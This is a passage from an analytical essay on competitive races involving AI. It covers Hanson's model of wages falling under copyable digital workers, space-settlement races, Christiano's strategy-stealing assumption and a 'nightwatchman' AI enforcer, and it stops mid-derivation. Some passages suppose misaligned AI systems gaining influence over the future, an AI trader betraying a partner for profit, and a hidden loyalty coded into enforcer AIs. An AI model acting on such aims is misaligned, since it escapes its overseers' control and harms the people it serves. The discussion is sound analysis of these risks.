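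Suppose accountants earn $40,000 a year. While an AI accountant costs $80,000 a year to run, nobody uses one. Once the cost falls below $40,000, firms add copies until one more would bring in only what it costs. When the cost reaches $20,000, they add copies until an accountant's work is worth $20,000 a year. Human accountants can't charge more than that for the same work.

The yearly cost of a machine consists of the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. In Hanson's model the wage is therefore

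w = (I + d)P,

where P is the price of a machine that can replace a worker, I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which P falls. If the machine costs $50,000, interest is 45% and its price falls at a rate of 35% a year, the wage is $40,000. As long as I and d stay the same, the wage falls as fast as the price of the machine.

This is a version of Thomas Malthus's argument that human populations would grow until people earned barely enough to live on. Human populations take generations to grow, and output has grown faster than population since the industrial revolution. But factories could make digital workers as fast as firms wanted them, so the number of workers could keep up with even a very fast-growing economy.

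### Falling wages in a booming economy

Hanson used figures he considered cautious, including labour receiving a quarter of output and computer prices halving every two years. Without machines that can replace workers, output in the model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. With them, it grows at a rate of 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. Growth speeds up because the economy no longer runs short of workers and because more of it depends on computers, which improve faster than other technology.

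The table applies these figures to an economy of one million people who each earn $40,000 a year when replacing them first becomes worthwhile.

| Years later | Yearly wage | Human and digital workers | Total yearly output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | 1 million | $160 billion | $160,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | 4.9 million | $394 billion | $80,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | 24 million | $969 billion | $40,000 |
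| 6 | $5,000 | 119 million | $2,385 billion | $20,000 |

After six years, the economy produces 15 times as much, but it has 119 times as many workers and each earns an eighth of the old wage. A person who lives on wages alone now has $5,000 a year. If that person had also owned a small share of the economy's capital that brought in $4,000 a year at the start, and had kept the same fraction of the total, it would now bring in about $60,000. People could therefore become very rich as a group while those who owned no capital could no longer live on their pay.

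Human wages could also hold up if people insisted on human service for some things, perhaps as a mark of status. If 5% of output went to work that only people can do, human wages would eventually rise along with output, and the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

Wages don't fall in every model. The economists Philip Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would greatly speed up growth and cut labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on whether natural resources run short and which technologies improve. For example, if labour's share fell from 60% of income to 6% while output per person rose twentyfold, the average person's pay would double.

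Hanson also cited his own projection, based on the history of economic growth, that around 2025 the world economy would start doubling every year or two. That hasn't happened, though he called the projection very uncertain. The missed date is weak evidence about the mechanism, because machines still can't replace most workers.

### The lives of copied workers

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes daily life in such an economy, where the digital workers are *ems*, computer emulations of particular human brains. Each em has the memories and habits of the person it copies. Hanson expects nearly all wages to be within about four times the cost of an em's hardware by the time employers can choose among ems of about 1,000 people. Most ems are copies of the few hundred most productive people, and they work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. *Spurs*, copies that exist for a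 single task or workday, do most of the work. Hanson thinks ems would see a spur's end as something they chose not to remember, rather than a death.

Competition explains the long hours. Suppose it costs $12 a day to run an em, however many hours it works. An em that works 8 hours has to earn $1.50 an hour to cover this, while one that works 12 hours needs only $1. Employers can order as many copies of the second em as they like, so the wage falls to $1 an hour. The first em then earns only $8 a day, so nobody has a financial reason to keep running it unless it works longer. Ems would still get some rest, because tired workers make mistakes, but only as much as raises their daily earnings.

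These workers are poor, but they need not feel hunger, pain or sickness, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. A 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on the blog Bayesian Investor described most of them as comfortable enough that they hardly seemed to need charity. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said he was describing a likely scenario, not advocating it. He expected all humans to retire, collectively rich, and thought the whole era might last only a year or two.

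Econlib's review of the book praised many of its points but called others overconfident. One of the book's main assumptions now looks doubtful. Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human abilities. Since then, language models have taken on a good deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated a human brain. This affects what digital workers would be like as well as when they would arrive, because an em would begin with a human being's love of play and company, while other digital workers might have no inner life at all.

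### What competition could remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that an economy of digital minds could keep growing after losing everything that made it worth having. One explanation for why people enjoy music, jokes and idle talk is that these helped their ancestors impress mates and allies. A good joke, for example, shows a quick mind. But a digital worker could prove its ability more efficiently with a test or an audited record, and time spent on jokes would then only reduce its output.

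Consciousness might disappear in a similar way. A digital mind could hand over its tasks to whichever specialised program did each best. If a collection of unconscious programs did the same work for less, a mind that kept a unified conscious self would lose its customers. Nobody knows whether consciousness makes work more expensive. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith raised the possibility that any mind able to reflect on itself and the world is conscious. If so, competition couldn't eliminate consciousness, though he was less hopeful about love and beauty.

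Even a small extra cost could eliminate a kind of digital worker, though. Suppose one kind costs $1.00 an hour to run and another costs $1.02, because part of its hardware supports experiences that don't help it work. Firms copy the cheaper kind until the wage is $1.00. The other kind then loses two cents an hour and disappears unless somebody pays the difference. A subsidy of 2% of all wages would save it. With wages at a quarter of output, as in Hanson's example, the subsidy would cost 0.5% of output, which a rich society could easily afford.

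But a country that subsidised its digital workers would have fewer resources for expansion or defence than a rival that didn't. This is why Bostrom turned to what he calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, such as a democratic world government or a dictatorship. It could tax minds that only work and grow to support those with lives worth living. It would have to exist before the minds that only work and grow became too powerful to tax, and it could become the tyranny that Carlsmith fears.

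The amount of authority needed would depend on the size of the handicap. Countries with different labour laws and tax rates compete today without the strictest disappearing, and a difference of half a percent of output is small by comparison. Bostrom's case for a singleton is stronger if the handicap is large, or if rivals can turn a small lead into conquest.

### When somebody pays for the value

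Allan Dafoe makes the most general version of this argument in *AI Governance* (2020). The pressure that leads racing developers to cut corners on safety can threaten anything else people value. When competition is intense and protecting a value makes it harder to compete, decision-makers are under pressure to give it up. Dafoe suggests that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies, though he doesn't measure these effects. He fears that, in the long run, countries, companies or AI systems with bad values could spread until nobody can displace them.

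This can happen without anyone intending it. Dafoe compares it to the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl and climate change though no one person or group was to blame.

But customers often pay for what they value, and when they do, preserving it can help a firm compete. Suppose one email service reads its users' messages to sell advertising, which earns it $2 a month per user. Another doesn't read messages and charges $2 a month instead. It will keep every user who thinks privacy is worth more than $2 a month. Dafoe's argument therefore applies to values that buyers, employees, voters and the law don't reward enough to cover the cost of preserving them.

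Markets can fail to reward good conduct when buyers can't tell who is keeping a promise, as with the shoppers who couldn't check a sales pitch, or when most of the harm falls on outsiders. In an economy of digital workers, they can also fail because the people who care may have little money. A person whose wage has fallen from $40,000 to $5,000 may value privacy as much as ever and still choose a free service that doesn't protect it. When a member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that markets reward goodness, he replied that they satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. If AI systems controlled most of the money, firms would mainly serve whatever those systems wanted.

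### Competing through AI and living on the proceeds

People may not need to be competitive themselves. Carlsmith distinguishes the labour that someone performs, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their sleeping children, the guard provides the labour, the parents' values direct it, and those values are about the children. Similarly, an AI system could work day and night for an owner who hardly works, and the owner could spend the profits on concerts even if the system didn't enjoy music.

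Suppose two owners each have $1 million in an economy where capital grows at 45% a year, compounded continuously. The first reinvests everything. The second spends 2% of their wealth each year on friends, gardens and music. After six years, the first has $14.9 million and the second has $13.2 million. An owner with a surplus can therefore spend 2% every year and still grow rich, whereas a digital worker whose pay only just covers its costs can't survive being 2% more expensive than its rivals.

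The second owner falls behind slowly, and after 50 years at these rates would be 37% as rich as the first. This gap hardly matters if each just wants a pleasant life, but it matters a great deal if they bid for the same land or if the richer one can use force. Falling behind matters even more against rivals that want only more resources.

Carlsmith himself finds this picture of the future strange and doubts that values and labour separate so neatly. It depends on people owning something and on institutions continuing to protect what they own. Some values also restrict how an AI system may compete, as the builder who forbade exaggeration found.

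The separation fails most clearly if the digital workers have experiences of their own. An owner who cares whether the workers are happy can't make up for their misery by spending the profits on concerts. The owner would have to pay the extra two cents an hour for workers with better lives, while competing against owners who didn't.

### Whether competition creates values of its own

In a talk published in January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition creates values as well as threatening them. He begins with plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean where conditions are much the same everywhere, yet no single best type has taken over. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others, so species specialise. Once one type becomes common, others gain by evolving to exploit its weaknesses, which limits how far it can spread.

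Millidge thinks many human values have a similar origin. Groups whose members help one another beat people who act alone. Friendship holds such groups together, anger deters cheats, and curiosity leads to useful discoveries. Alexander said spare resources help protect values from competition, but Millidge expects behaviour to drift without competitive pressure, mostly towards things nobody would value. AI systems might cooperate better than people, because they could inspect one another's internal states and remember all their past dealings.

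By his own account, this kind of cooperation requires that the parties have roughly equal power, gain from trade, expect to meet again and have a limited ability to calculate. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out, each time, whether a theft would benefit them. An AI system that could work this out might not need the rule.

One reply to Millidge was that cooperation for gain isn't friendship. Suppose two AI traders share information because each earns $100 a day from it. If one can make $500 by betraying the other and would lose only $300 in future business, it has a financial incentive to do so, whereas a friend would care about the other's loss. A sufficiently capable AI system also wouldn't need to feel curious, because it could work out when exploring would be worthwhile.

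Another reader pointed out that companies have reputations, form alliances and keep agreements, but that a world of only companies would be dead. A third noted that people evolved to cooperate with others of similar power, and that their treatment of weaker animals is not encouraging. Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce good values and that AI systems could cooperate with each other without including humans.

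The plankton are good evidence that competition doesn't make everything alike, but variety can exist without anyone to value it. Human evolution is better evidence for Millidge because it produced creatures who love their friends. But it is a single case, and it happened among beings who could not copy themselves, read one another's minds or calculate every betrayal in advance. Whether digital workers would develop similar bonds may depend on how far they share those limits, which their designers could partly decide.

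### Limiting the number of copies

In the economy in the table, a firm that employed only people and kept paying them $40,000 would be unlikely to survive, because by the sixth year its rivals would get the same work for $5,000. To stay in business, it would have to cut pay to about $5,000 too. Governments could try to limit copying everywhere at once. Hanson says in *The Age of Em* that strong global coordination could keep wages from falling this way, but that it would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

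The model also gives a rough estimate of the effects of stopping later. If everyone switched off all the digital workers after six years, output would fall by about 70%. Yet the average human wage would rise from $5,000 to about $169,000, because there would be plenty of buildings and equipment and very few workers to use them. People who lived on wages would gain, so this is not strictly a negative-sum dynamic. People who lived on capital would lose about 70% of their income and would have good reason to resist.

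The estimate assumes that people could return to the jobs immediately. If they had lost the skills, as the food companies' planners had, output would fall much further and wages would rise much less.

Wider ownership would protect people without stopping the copying. Hanson advised everyone to hold assets or insurance for when wages collapse. In the example, capital income that starts at a tenth of a person's wage grows in six years to one and a half times that original wage. A government could give every citizen such a share fairly cheaply before the boom. If it waited until afterwards, it would have to take the same share from owners who had become much richer and might no longer need anyone else's work.

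## A race to settle space

If companies could copy digital workers, they could also send them to other stars in probes that would need to carry only data and enough machinery to start a colony. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that two grams of storage as dense as DNA could hold maps of a million people's brain connections. If several owners had AI systems that could build such probes, each system might serve its owner best by reaching unclaimed stars first, and together the systems might use up much of what they found on the way. Nobody has launched such a probe, so the evidence consists of a 1998 model and arguments about physics and values.

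### Hanson's model of the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson models settlement spreading from star to star, where each star belongs to whoever lands there first. A colony builds up resources and launches "seeds", probes that can each found another colony. At each stop the colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how fast and how far to send them, and how well to protect them against dust and cosmic rays.

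The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is

G = R/(C · A),

where R is the resources the colony has gathered, C is the cost of a seed and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the trip. If the next colony is x light-years away and T years pass between one landing and the next, settlement advances at an average speed of x/T. Colonists at the front make this speed as high as they can while keeping G at 1 or more. If G were above 1, they would have seeds to spare and could use that margin to fly further or leave earlier. Sooner or later some colonists would do so and take the lead. At the front, G therefore falls to 1, and of all the seeds a colony launches, only one survives on average.

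Suppose a colony gathers 1,024 units of resources in 50 years. Each seed takes one unit to build and flies at half the speed of light, and dust destroys half the remaining seeds every 10 light-years. A wasteful colonist uses all the resources to build seeds. Halving 1,024 ten times leaves one, so the seeds can reach a star 100 light-years away. A thrifty colonist keeps seven eighths of the resources to live on and launches 128 seeds, which can reach a star 70 light-years away.

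| | Wasteful colonist | Thrifty colonist |
|---|---|---|
| Resources kept at each star | 0 | 896 |
| Seeds launched | 1,024 | 128 |
| Distance to the next colony (light-years) | 100 | 70 |
| Years between landings | 250 | 190 |
| Average speed (share of light speed) | 40% | 36.8% |
| Distance covered in 10,000 years (light-years) | 4,000 | 3,684 |

The wasteful colonist uses eight times as many resources at each star to advance about 9% faster. After 10,000 years, the thrifty colonist is more than 300 light-years behind and finds the best stars occupied. A colonist who kept half the resources would be only 2% slower than the wasteful one, but would still fall behind over time. If colonies differ in how much they keep and their descendants inherit the habit, the front of the expansion will eventually consist of colonies that keep almost nothing.

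If seeds were twice as hardy, dust would destroy half of them every 20 light-years instead of every 10, and the wasteful colonist could send 32 seeds instead of 1,024. That colonist would therefore use up to 32 times as many resources to make each one. Colonists also gain by staying at a star while their resources are growing quickly, and they leave once that growth slows.

### What the front leaves behind

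Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning tree trunks. Colonists in a hurry use only what they can quickly turn into seeds. Building structures to collect most of a star's light, for instance, might take too long to be worthwhile. Large amounts of resources therefore survive in the model, although people often cite the paper for the idea that a race would use up everything. The loss depends on what share of a star system's resources colonists can use quickly, which nobody knows.

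It is less clear that anyone would enjoy what remains. Colonists who fall behind and keep their ancestors' preferences use what they have to catch up, rather than to build a lasting civilisation. A slower wave with different preferences could follow and live on what the first wave ignored. Hanson calculates that a second wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half as much space. The thrifty colonists in the table move at 92% of the wasteful ones' speed, so they could reach about 78% as much. But they would need to find enough resources at each star to live there and still launch seeds.

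Hanson built the model partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. A front that passed long ago might leave behind a quiet region with a few untouched stars like the Sun. Astronomers would see the same thing if no front had ever come, so this observation doesn't support the model.

### How much a race would burn

The result depends on selection acting over many generations. Suppose one kind of colonist loses 1% of its numbers relative to its rivals at each stop. After 1,000 stops spaced 100 light-years apart, a journey roughly the width of the galaxy, it has less than a twenty-thousandth of its original share. *Space races*, a reply to Hanson, points out that probes might fly directly to very distant destinations, so there would be few generations and the same colonist might lose only 1% in total. Rivals could still choose to race, but selection would do much less to remove those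 who didn't.

Racing may also take little energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that probes could reach about 10 billion galaxies. Sending a one-kilogram probe to each at 99% of the speed of light would take, at minimum, less than a minute of the Sun's output. At 99.9%, the probes would need about three and a half times as much energy, which is still less than a minute of the Sun's output. A probe to a galaxy a billion light-years away would then arrive about nine million years earlier (ignoring the expansion of the universe). Using even more energy would save little additional time, because nothing can go faster than light.

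These figures leave out losses at launch and the energy needed to slow down on arrival, and rivals could send more or heavier probes. According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a recent proposal for governing space, it is unclear whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to use it in a race. The race could therefore waste most of what settlers reach or almost none of it.

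Hanson also assumes that colonies have varied values, choose their own strategies and have no better technology left to discover. Above all, he assumes that nobody enforces claims to empty stars. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Why property rights would prevent the loss

Two civilisations want resources to live on, and 1,000 identical stars lie between them. If each spends a tenth of every star's resources on expansion, each gets 500 stars and keeps the equivalent of 450 stars' resources. If one races by spending four tenths, it reaches 800 stars first and keeps 480 stars' worth, while the other keeps 180. If both race, each gets 500 stars but keeps only 300 stars' worth. Each civilisation keeps more by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, each keeps a third less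 than if neither had.

An agreed boundary would give each civilisation 500 stars regardless of who arrived first. Neither would gain by hurrying, so each would keep 450 stars' worth. But each has to believe that the other will respect the boundary for thousands of years.

Distance makes cheating hard to punish. If someone 100 light-years away launches a probe at 99% of the speed of light, the target sees the launch a century later, about a year before the probe arrives. Forethought notes that neighbouring galaxies might not learn of a conquest for millions of years, and that each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. It also cites an observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, but a message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

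An agreement would be far easier to enforce before anyone left, because all the probes would start from one solar system, where rivals could inspect one another's launch sites. The rivals would also lose little by waiting together, since a century's delay is tiny compared with the roughly 30 billion years it would take to reach most of the reachable galaxies, and nobody yet depends on anything out there. But a rival that waited alone might lose its chance. If one probe left at 99% of the speed of light and a pursuer set off a century later at 99.9%, the pursuer would need 11,000 years to catch up.

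The contest may begin within the solar system. *How to make the future better* suggests that a country or company could get up to a billion times as much energy there as Earth receives in sunlight. With that energy, it could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent dominance without fighting anyone. Rivals would probably have to agree on how to share the resources needed to reach distant stars before agreeing on how to share the stars themselves.

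### When good values can copy their rivals

Even without an agreement, the strategy-stealing assumption offers some hope to people who want a good future. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence. Christiano means *flexible influence*, which its holders can later use for whatever they want.

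Suppose one civilisation wants happy people and another wants only paperclips. Both do best by gathering resources first and using them later, so the civilisation that wants happy people can expand just as quickly as the other and needs to differ only in what it finally builds.

Christiano lists several ways this can fail. AI systems and institutions may be easier to build for goals whose success is easy to check, such as making paperclips. Groups with simple goals may also cooperate more easily. People may have to survive the whole contest to decide how to use what they win, while a rival with a fixed goal needs no survivors. Some values may be easier to argue for than others. An actor can also extort concessions by threatening to destroy what others care about.

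A small game from a later discussion of the assumption shows that caring about more than one's own victory can be a handicap. Civilisation A values its own control of the future at 3, control by its rival B at 2, and the destruction of both at 0. B values its own control at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first, then B, and each may surrender, wait or gamble on a weapon that gives it control 60% of the time and otherwise destroys both. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of control.

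Gambling is worth 1.8 to B and waiting is worth 1.5, so B will gamble if A waits. A can therefore expect 1.2 from waiting, compared with 1.8 from gambling and 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders the future to an equally strong rival because it minds destruction more than defeat.

Christiano also considers people who care less about the distant future than their rivals do. If they use up half their resources today, they have half as much influence later, but can then grow as fast as anyone. He treats this as a single loss that doesn't otherwise change the contest. In the comments, Wei Dai replied that a single loss could still destroy much of the future's potential value. Dai also argued that an AI system that defers to its user will inherit the user's mistakes, while a misaligned rival can plan without them. Christiano answered that a user could leave the detailed strategy to the AI and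 just ask it to gain influence and keep that influence under the user's control. But he agreed that people might give their resources to AI systems with other aims, and said this probably belonged on his list.

### Rivals that only want to grow

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith worried most about what he called *locusts*, actors that want to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. A paperclip maker that reaches a new galaxy wants to keep most of it for paperclips, while locusts would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The paperclip maker would sign a treaty against such waste because it would end up with more paperclips. But locusts would gain nothing from the treaty, since they have no use for the resources it would save.

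A civilisation that cares about living well can match the locusts only if it doesn't have to burn everything it wants to keep. If the wildfire comparison is right, only some of the resources at each star add speed, so the civilisation could burn those as fast as the locusts do, then settle down and live on the rest. If every unit of resources adds speed, it can't keep any without falling behind. With the figures used for the two colonists, a civilisation that kept half its resources would be only 2% slower than the wasteful one, but this loss would recur at every stop, whereas Christiano's happens once.

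Carlsmith gives other reasons good values could be at a disadvantage, besides a refusal to lie and the need to protect frail people. The winning strategy might involve suffering or exploitation, which a good actor would see as a loss even if it won. Rivals may also think less before they act.

Guarding against changes in values also takes time. If the wasteful colonist spent ten extra years at each star checking that the minds in the new colony still shared its aims, it would fall about 150 light-years behind an otherwise identical rival within 10,000 years. A rival that didn't care what its descendants valued could skip the checks.

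Locusts may never exist, since nobody has an obvious reason to create them, but Carlsmith worries that competition rewards small steps in their direction. Colonists who at first want speed as a means to something else may do slightly better if they come to want it for its own sake. He also thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because they would have to be intelligent and inventive to build spacecraft and solve new problems. Even so, he thinks such a world could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to let competition run unchecked.

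### Whether space favours defence

The harm locusts could do depends partly on whether they could take stars that others had already settled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that star systems seem easier to defend than to attack. An attacker has to cross an enormous distance and gains little from fighting over the system, while defenders could surround it with a cloud of dust that would almost certainly destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. But the paper says there is no known standard study of the question, and that popular fiction tends to assume the opposite.

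One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80% chance that space mostly favours defence, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter reasoned that whoever reaches a star first could defend it with a small fraction of its resources, but also mentioned a serious objection, that the most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets because they can't dodge.

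The 20% figure assumes that locusts take everything when attack has the advantage and waste nothing when defence does. But defence protects a star only after someone has settled it, and it strengthens the reason to race because the first settlers can stay for good. If the race wasted a tenth of all resources in the 80% of cases where defence has the advantage, the expected loss would rise to 28%.

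Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident that space favours defence, and their confidence plainly surprised him. If they are wrong, peaceful civilisations would need large arsenals against locusts, who would not want to limit theirs. Arguments from human history haven't settled the matter. Torres argued in Nautilus, using evolutionary biology and international relations theory, that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture of universal conflict largely flawed and warns that it could delay settlement. Better evidence would have to come from physics and engineering, for example on how well dust clouds stop fast probes.

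Some dangers would remain even if every star could be defended against invasion. Physicists can't rule out *vacuum decay*, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought cites an estimate of about a 25% chance that someone with the most advanced possible technology could trigger it deliberately, and the commenter's own estimate was about 40%. A civilisation could also create suffering on a vast scale within its borders, where nobody else could stop it.

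### Who would limit the competition

Bostrom's single world authority could apply Carlsmith's remedy and keep locusts from arising or growing too strong. Carlsmith fears that this could bring tyranny, and he compares such control to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

Forethought proposes putting an enforcer on every probe able to start a race. This "nightwatchman" would be a superintelligent AI stronger than anything else in the colony it helps to found. It would stop the colony from launching probes without a copy of the nightwatchman, seizing stars that belong to others, or breaking agreed limits on racing. It would also prevent vacuum decay and extreme suffering, but otherwise let the colonists govern themselves. A space governance supplement to the scenario *AI 2040* mentions the idea in passing, and others had suggested similar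 systems before.

Such a system solves the problem of distance, because the enforcer is already there when someone breaks a rule. It also puts an unbeatable power in every inhabited star system. If its designers hid a loyalty to themselves in the code, they would rule every colony. If every nightwatchman had the same flaw, every colony could suffer from it at once. Different designs would avoid this but would raise the chance that at least one fails. A bad rule could also last for a very long time, and enforcement might require watching every large factory. Forethought itself would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen could enforce only a narrow set of rules.

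How reliable the nightwatchmen must be depends on what they are meant to prevent. If one in a billion failed and each of 10 billion galaxies had a single nightwatchman, there would be about ten failures. Ten galaxies that raced for more stars might do little harm if their neighbours had already settled and could defend themselves. But a single galaxy that triggered vacuum decay could destroy everything within its reach. A limit on racing would therefore need less surveillance than a ban on triggering vacuum decay, and it could expire once no empty stars were left.

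A limit on launches is also less dangerous than a ban on locust-like values. An inspector can count probes and measure their speed, but someone enforcing a ban on values would have to examine minds and decide which aims are acceptable, and that power would be easy to turn against dissenters. If defence is easier than attack in space, locusts that can't launch probes can do little harm outside their own system, so a limit on launches might be enough. If attack is easier, an enforcer would have to limit weapons as well, and the case for having one would depend much more on who controlled it.

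## What the cases share, where they differ and when dependence matters

Trading firms race every day and the race to settle space may never happen, but in both, an actor that slows down alone loses what it was competing for. The table compares all eight cases. "Leaving" here means giving up the AI system or the extra speed, not necessarily going out of business.

| Case | Prize | What is lost | Who bears the loss | Evidence | If one leaves | If all leave together | Does society depend on AI? |
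|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | Profit from outdated prices | Spending on speed | Investors and trading firms | Strong on the prize, weak on the spending | It loses nearly every race | Almost no cost | No |
| Medical billing | Disputed payments | Staff time, software, delayed care | Patients, employers, both sides | Moderate, much of it from interested parties | It loses revenue | Cheap, if payment rules change too | No |
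| Job applications | A job | Information about applicants | Employers and able applicants | Good on the lost information, modelled on who gets hired | Its chances fall | Cheap, but weak applicants lose | No |
| Models trained on approval | Sales, votes, attention | Honesty | Audiences and honest rivals | Experiments, mostly with simulated audiences | It loses customers | Almost no cost | No |
| AI developers | The first very powerful AI | Safety | Everyone | Models and expert opinion | It loses the prize and still faces the danger | Delayed benefits | No |
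| Automated firms | Market share | Control over the firms | Owners, then everyone | Scenarios and models | It loses its market | Cheap early, very costly late | Only later |
| Digital workers | Profit from cheap labour | Wages, perhaps leisure and consciousness | People without capital, perhaps the workers | Economic models | Rivals undercut it | Output falls steeply | Once the economy relies on them |
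| Settling space | Unclaimed stars | Resources burned for speed | Settlers and their descendants | One model and arguments from physics | Rivals take the stars | Cheap before launch, hard afterwards | Not for the race |

The evidence gets weaker as the possible loss gets larger. The best-measured race costs an investor about 53p on a £10,000 trade. For races in which people could lose their livelihoods, their control over society or their lives, we have only models, scenarios and opinions. The London data show that the basic mechanism operates in a real market, but they don't show how far it would go in an economy of automated firms.

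### Five candidate conditions

In all eight cases, a participant who quits alone ends up worse off than by staying. Four other conditions, which together with this one might be expected to produce a wasteful race, don't fit every case without changes: rewards depend on relative position, much of the effort helps nobody else, nobody can keep new entrants out, and nobody can enforce an agreement.

Value can go to waste even where relative position doesn't matter. The 1,000 firms that overuse a river each earn £10 per unit whatever the others do. A hospital that records more complications also gets paid more whether or not other hospitals do the same, at least until insurers cut everybody's prices. Batch auctions can end a race to be first, but the firms on the river aren't racing, so the remedy there has to be a limit on use or a charge for the damage.

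Effort spent on gaining a lead of ten microseconds is useless, but digital workers would produce an enormous amount that people want. AI developers do useful work too, but they waste safety by giving it up to finish sooner. Waste is therefore better judged by whether the last bit of effort takes more from everyone together than it gives them, counting any harm or risk to outsiders.

Wasteful races can also happen without open entry. Six firms dominated the London trading races, and a rival hospital can't open quickly. But newcomers make the waste worse, partly because they can take whatever existing competitors give up by holding back. This matters most in job applications, where an extra person needs only a few minutes and an AI system to apply.

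Rival states struggle to limit their competition because they can't enforce an agreement, and so do colonies many light-years apart. In several other cases, an exchange, a group of insurers or a job site could set stricter rules but hasn't. In those cases, it matters what the rule-maker would gain or lose by acting. Exchanges, for example, earn money from the race.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, proposes a different set of five conditions as necessary and sufficient for a "structural tragedy": there are several independent actors, their choices harm one another, each does better by defecting whatever the others do, all would prefer that everyone held back, and enforcement is difficult. Dasdan uses them to explain why people still work about twice the 15 hours a week that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930, although output per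 hour has risen about eightfold. A firm that turned its gains into shorter hours would lose ground to one that expanded. Hours could also have stayed long without a structural tragedy, if workers prefer more income to more leisure.

Dasdan's conditions describe the builders well but exclude some of the other cases. Weak job applicants gain from AI-written letters, and owners of capital gain from digital workers, so not everyone would prefer to stop. The conditions also don't cover two states that race only out of mistrust, as can happen in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

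Across these cases, a race wastes value when each participant does better by staying in than by being the only one to leave, the last bit of effort leaves everyone, taken together, worse off, and nobody who could impose a limit does so. The waste grows when rewards depend on relative position and when anyone can enter.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

A trading firm that leaves the race while its rivals continue wins nothing, so it will leave once racing is no longer profitable. But an AI developer may keep racing even at an expected loss, because leaving would still expose it to any disaster the others cause.

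Something similar can happen with a product that people could easily live without. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with real payments that measured what TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students. The students benefited by the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use of a platform as given. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use, the benefit became a loss, and some active users would prefer that the platform did not exist.

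According to a brief on an earlier version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok while others in their network stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Students may care more than most people about what their friends are doing, so the amounts could be smaller for other groups. But the experiment showed directly that people can want to stay in something and also want it to end, which mostly has to be inferred in the AI cases.

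Races between AI users can therefore start in a society that does not depend on AI. In all eight cases, the race requires only that each participant would lose by being the first to stop.

Dependence is a separate problem that can exist without a race. Suppose a city's power grid becomes so complicated that only AI can balance it. One household can disconnect and run a generator at modest cost, but the whole city can't. The table shows the four combinations of race and dependence.

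| | Leaving together is cheap | Leaving together is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone is cheap | No trap: people use AI because they like it | Dependence without a race: the city's power grid |
| Leaving alone is costly | A race that a rule could end: microsecond trading | A race with dependence: automated food companies after ten years |

When participants would lose little by leaving together, they mainly have to coordinate. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes research on how people adopt a technology once enough others have. Leaving can work in the same way. Suppose one of ten firms will drop its AI unprompted, a second will follow once one firm has left, a third once two have, and so on. Then all ten leave. But if the second firm waits for two others to leave instead of one, only the first firm leaves.

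The firms could avoid this by agreeing to leave on the same day, with the agreement binding only if all ten sign. A firm therefore risks little by signing. The agreement must still be enforceable on the day, and some firms may refuse to sign unless they are paid.

Dependence makes such a promise useless, because firms and their customers would refuse to leave even if everyone else agreed to. Lost skills are one cause of dependence, and mass adoption can be another. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* also cites work by Arthur showing that a widely used product can be a better choice than a superior rival because of what users have learned, the number of other users and the savings from large-scale production. AI planning could stay in use for those reasons even if human planning would have served the country better.

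So a race can start without dependence, but dependence then adds a second barrier to ending it, as with the food companies that had lost their human planners. Some dependence is still worthwhile, since people depend on electricity because it is so useful. The danger is greatest where a wasteful race and growing dependence occur together, as they might with automated firms.

### When an agreement to hold back lasts

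Competitors who meet repeatedly can sometimes keep an agreement without a court to enforce it, because each has future gains to lose. Suppose two actors compete for a prize of 100 in every period. If both hold back, each gets 50. If both race, each gets 25, as in the builders' contest. An actor that breaks the agreement gets 100 per period until the other notices, after which both race.

Let d be the discount factor, meaning how much one unit received next period is worth now, and let k be the number of periods before the other actor notices. Holding back forever is worth

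50 + 50d + 50d² + … = 50/(1 − d).

Cheating brings 100 for k periods and 25 in each period after that, which is worth

[100(1 − dᵏ) + 25dᵏ]/(1 − d).

Holding back is at least as good when 50 ≥ 100 − 75dᵏ, which simplifies to

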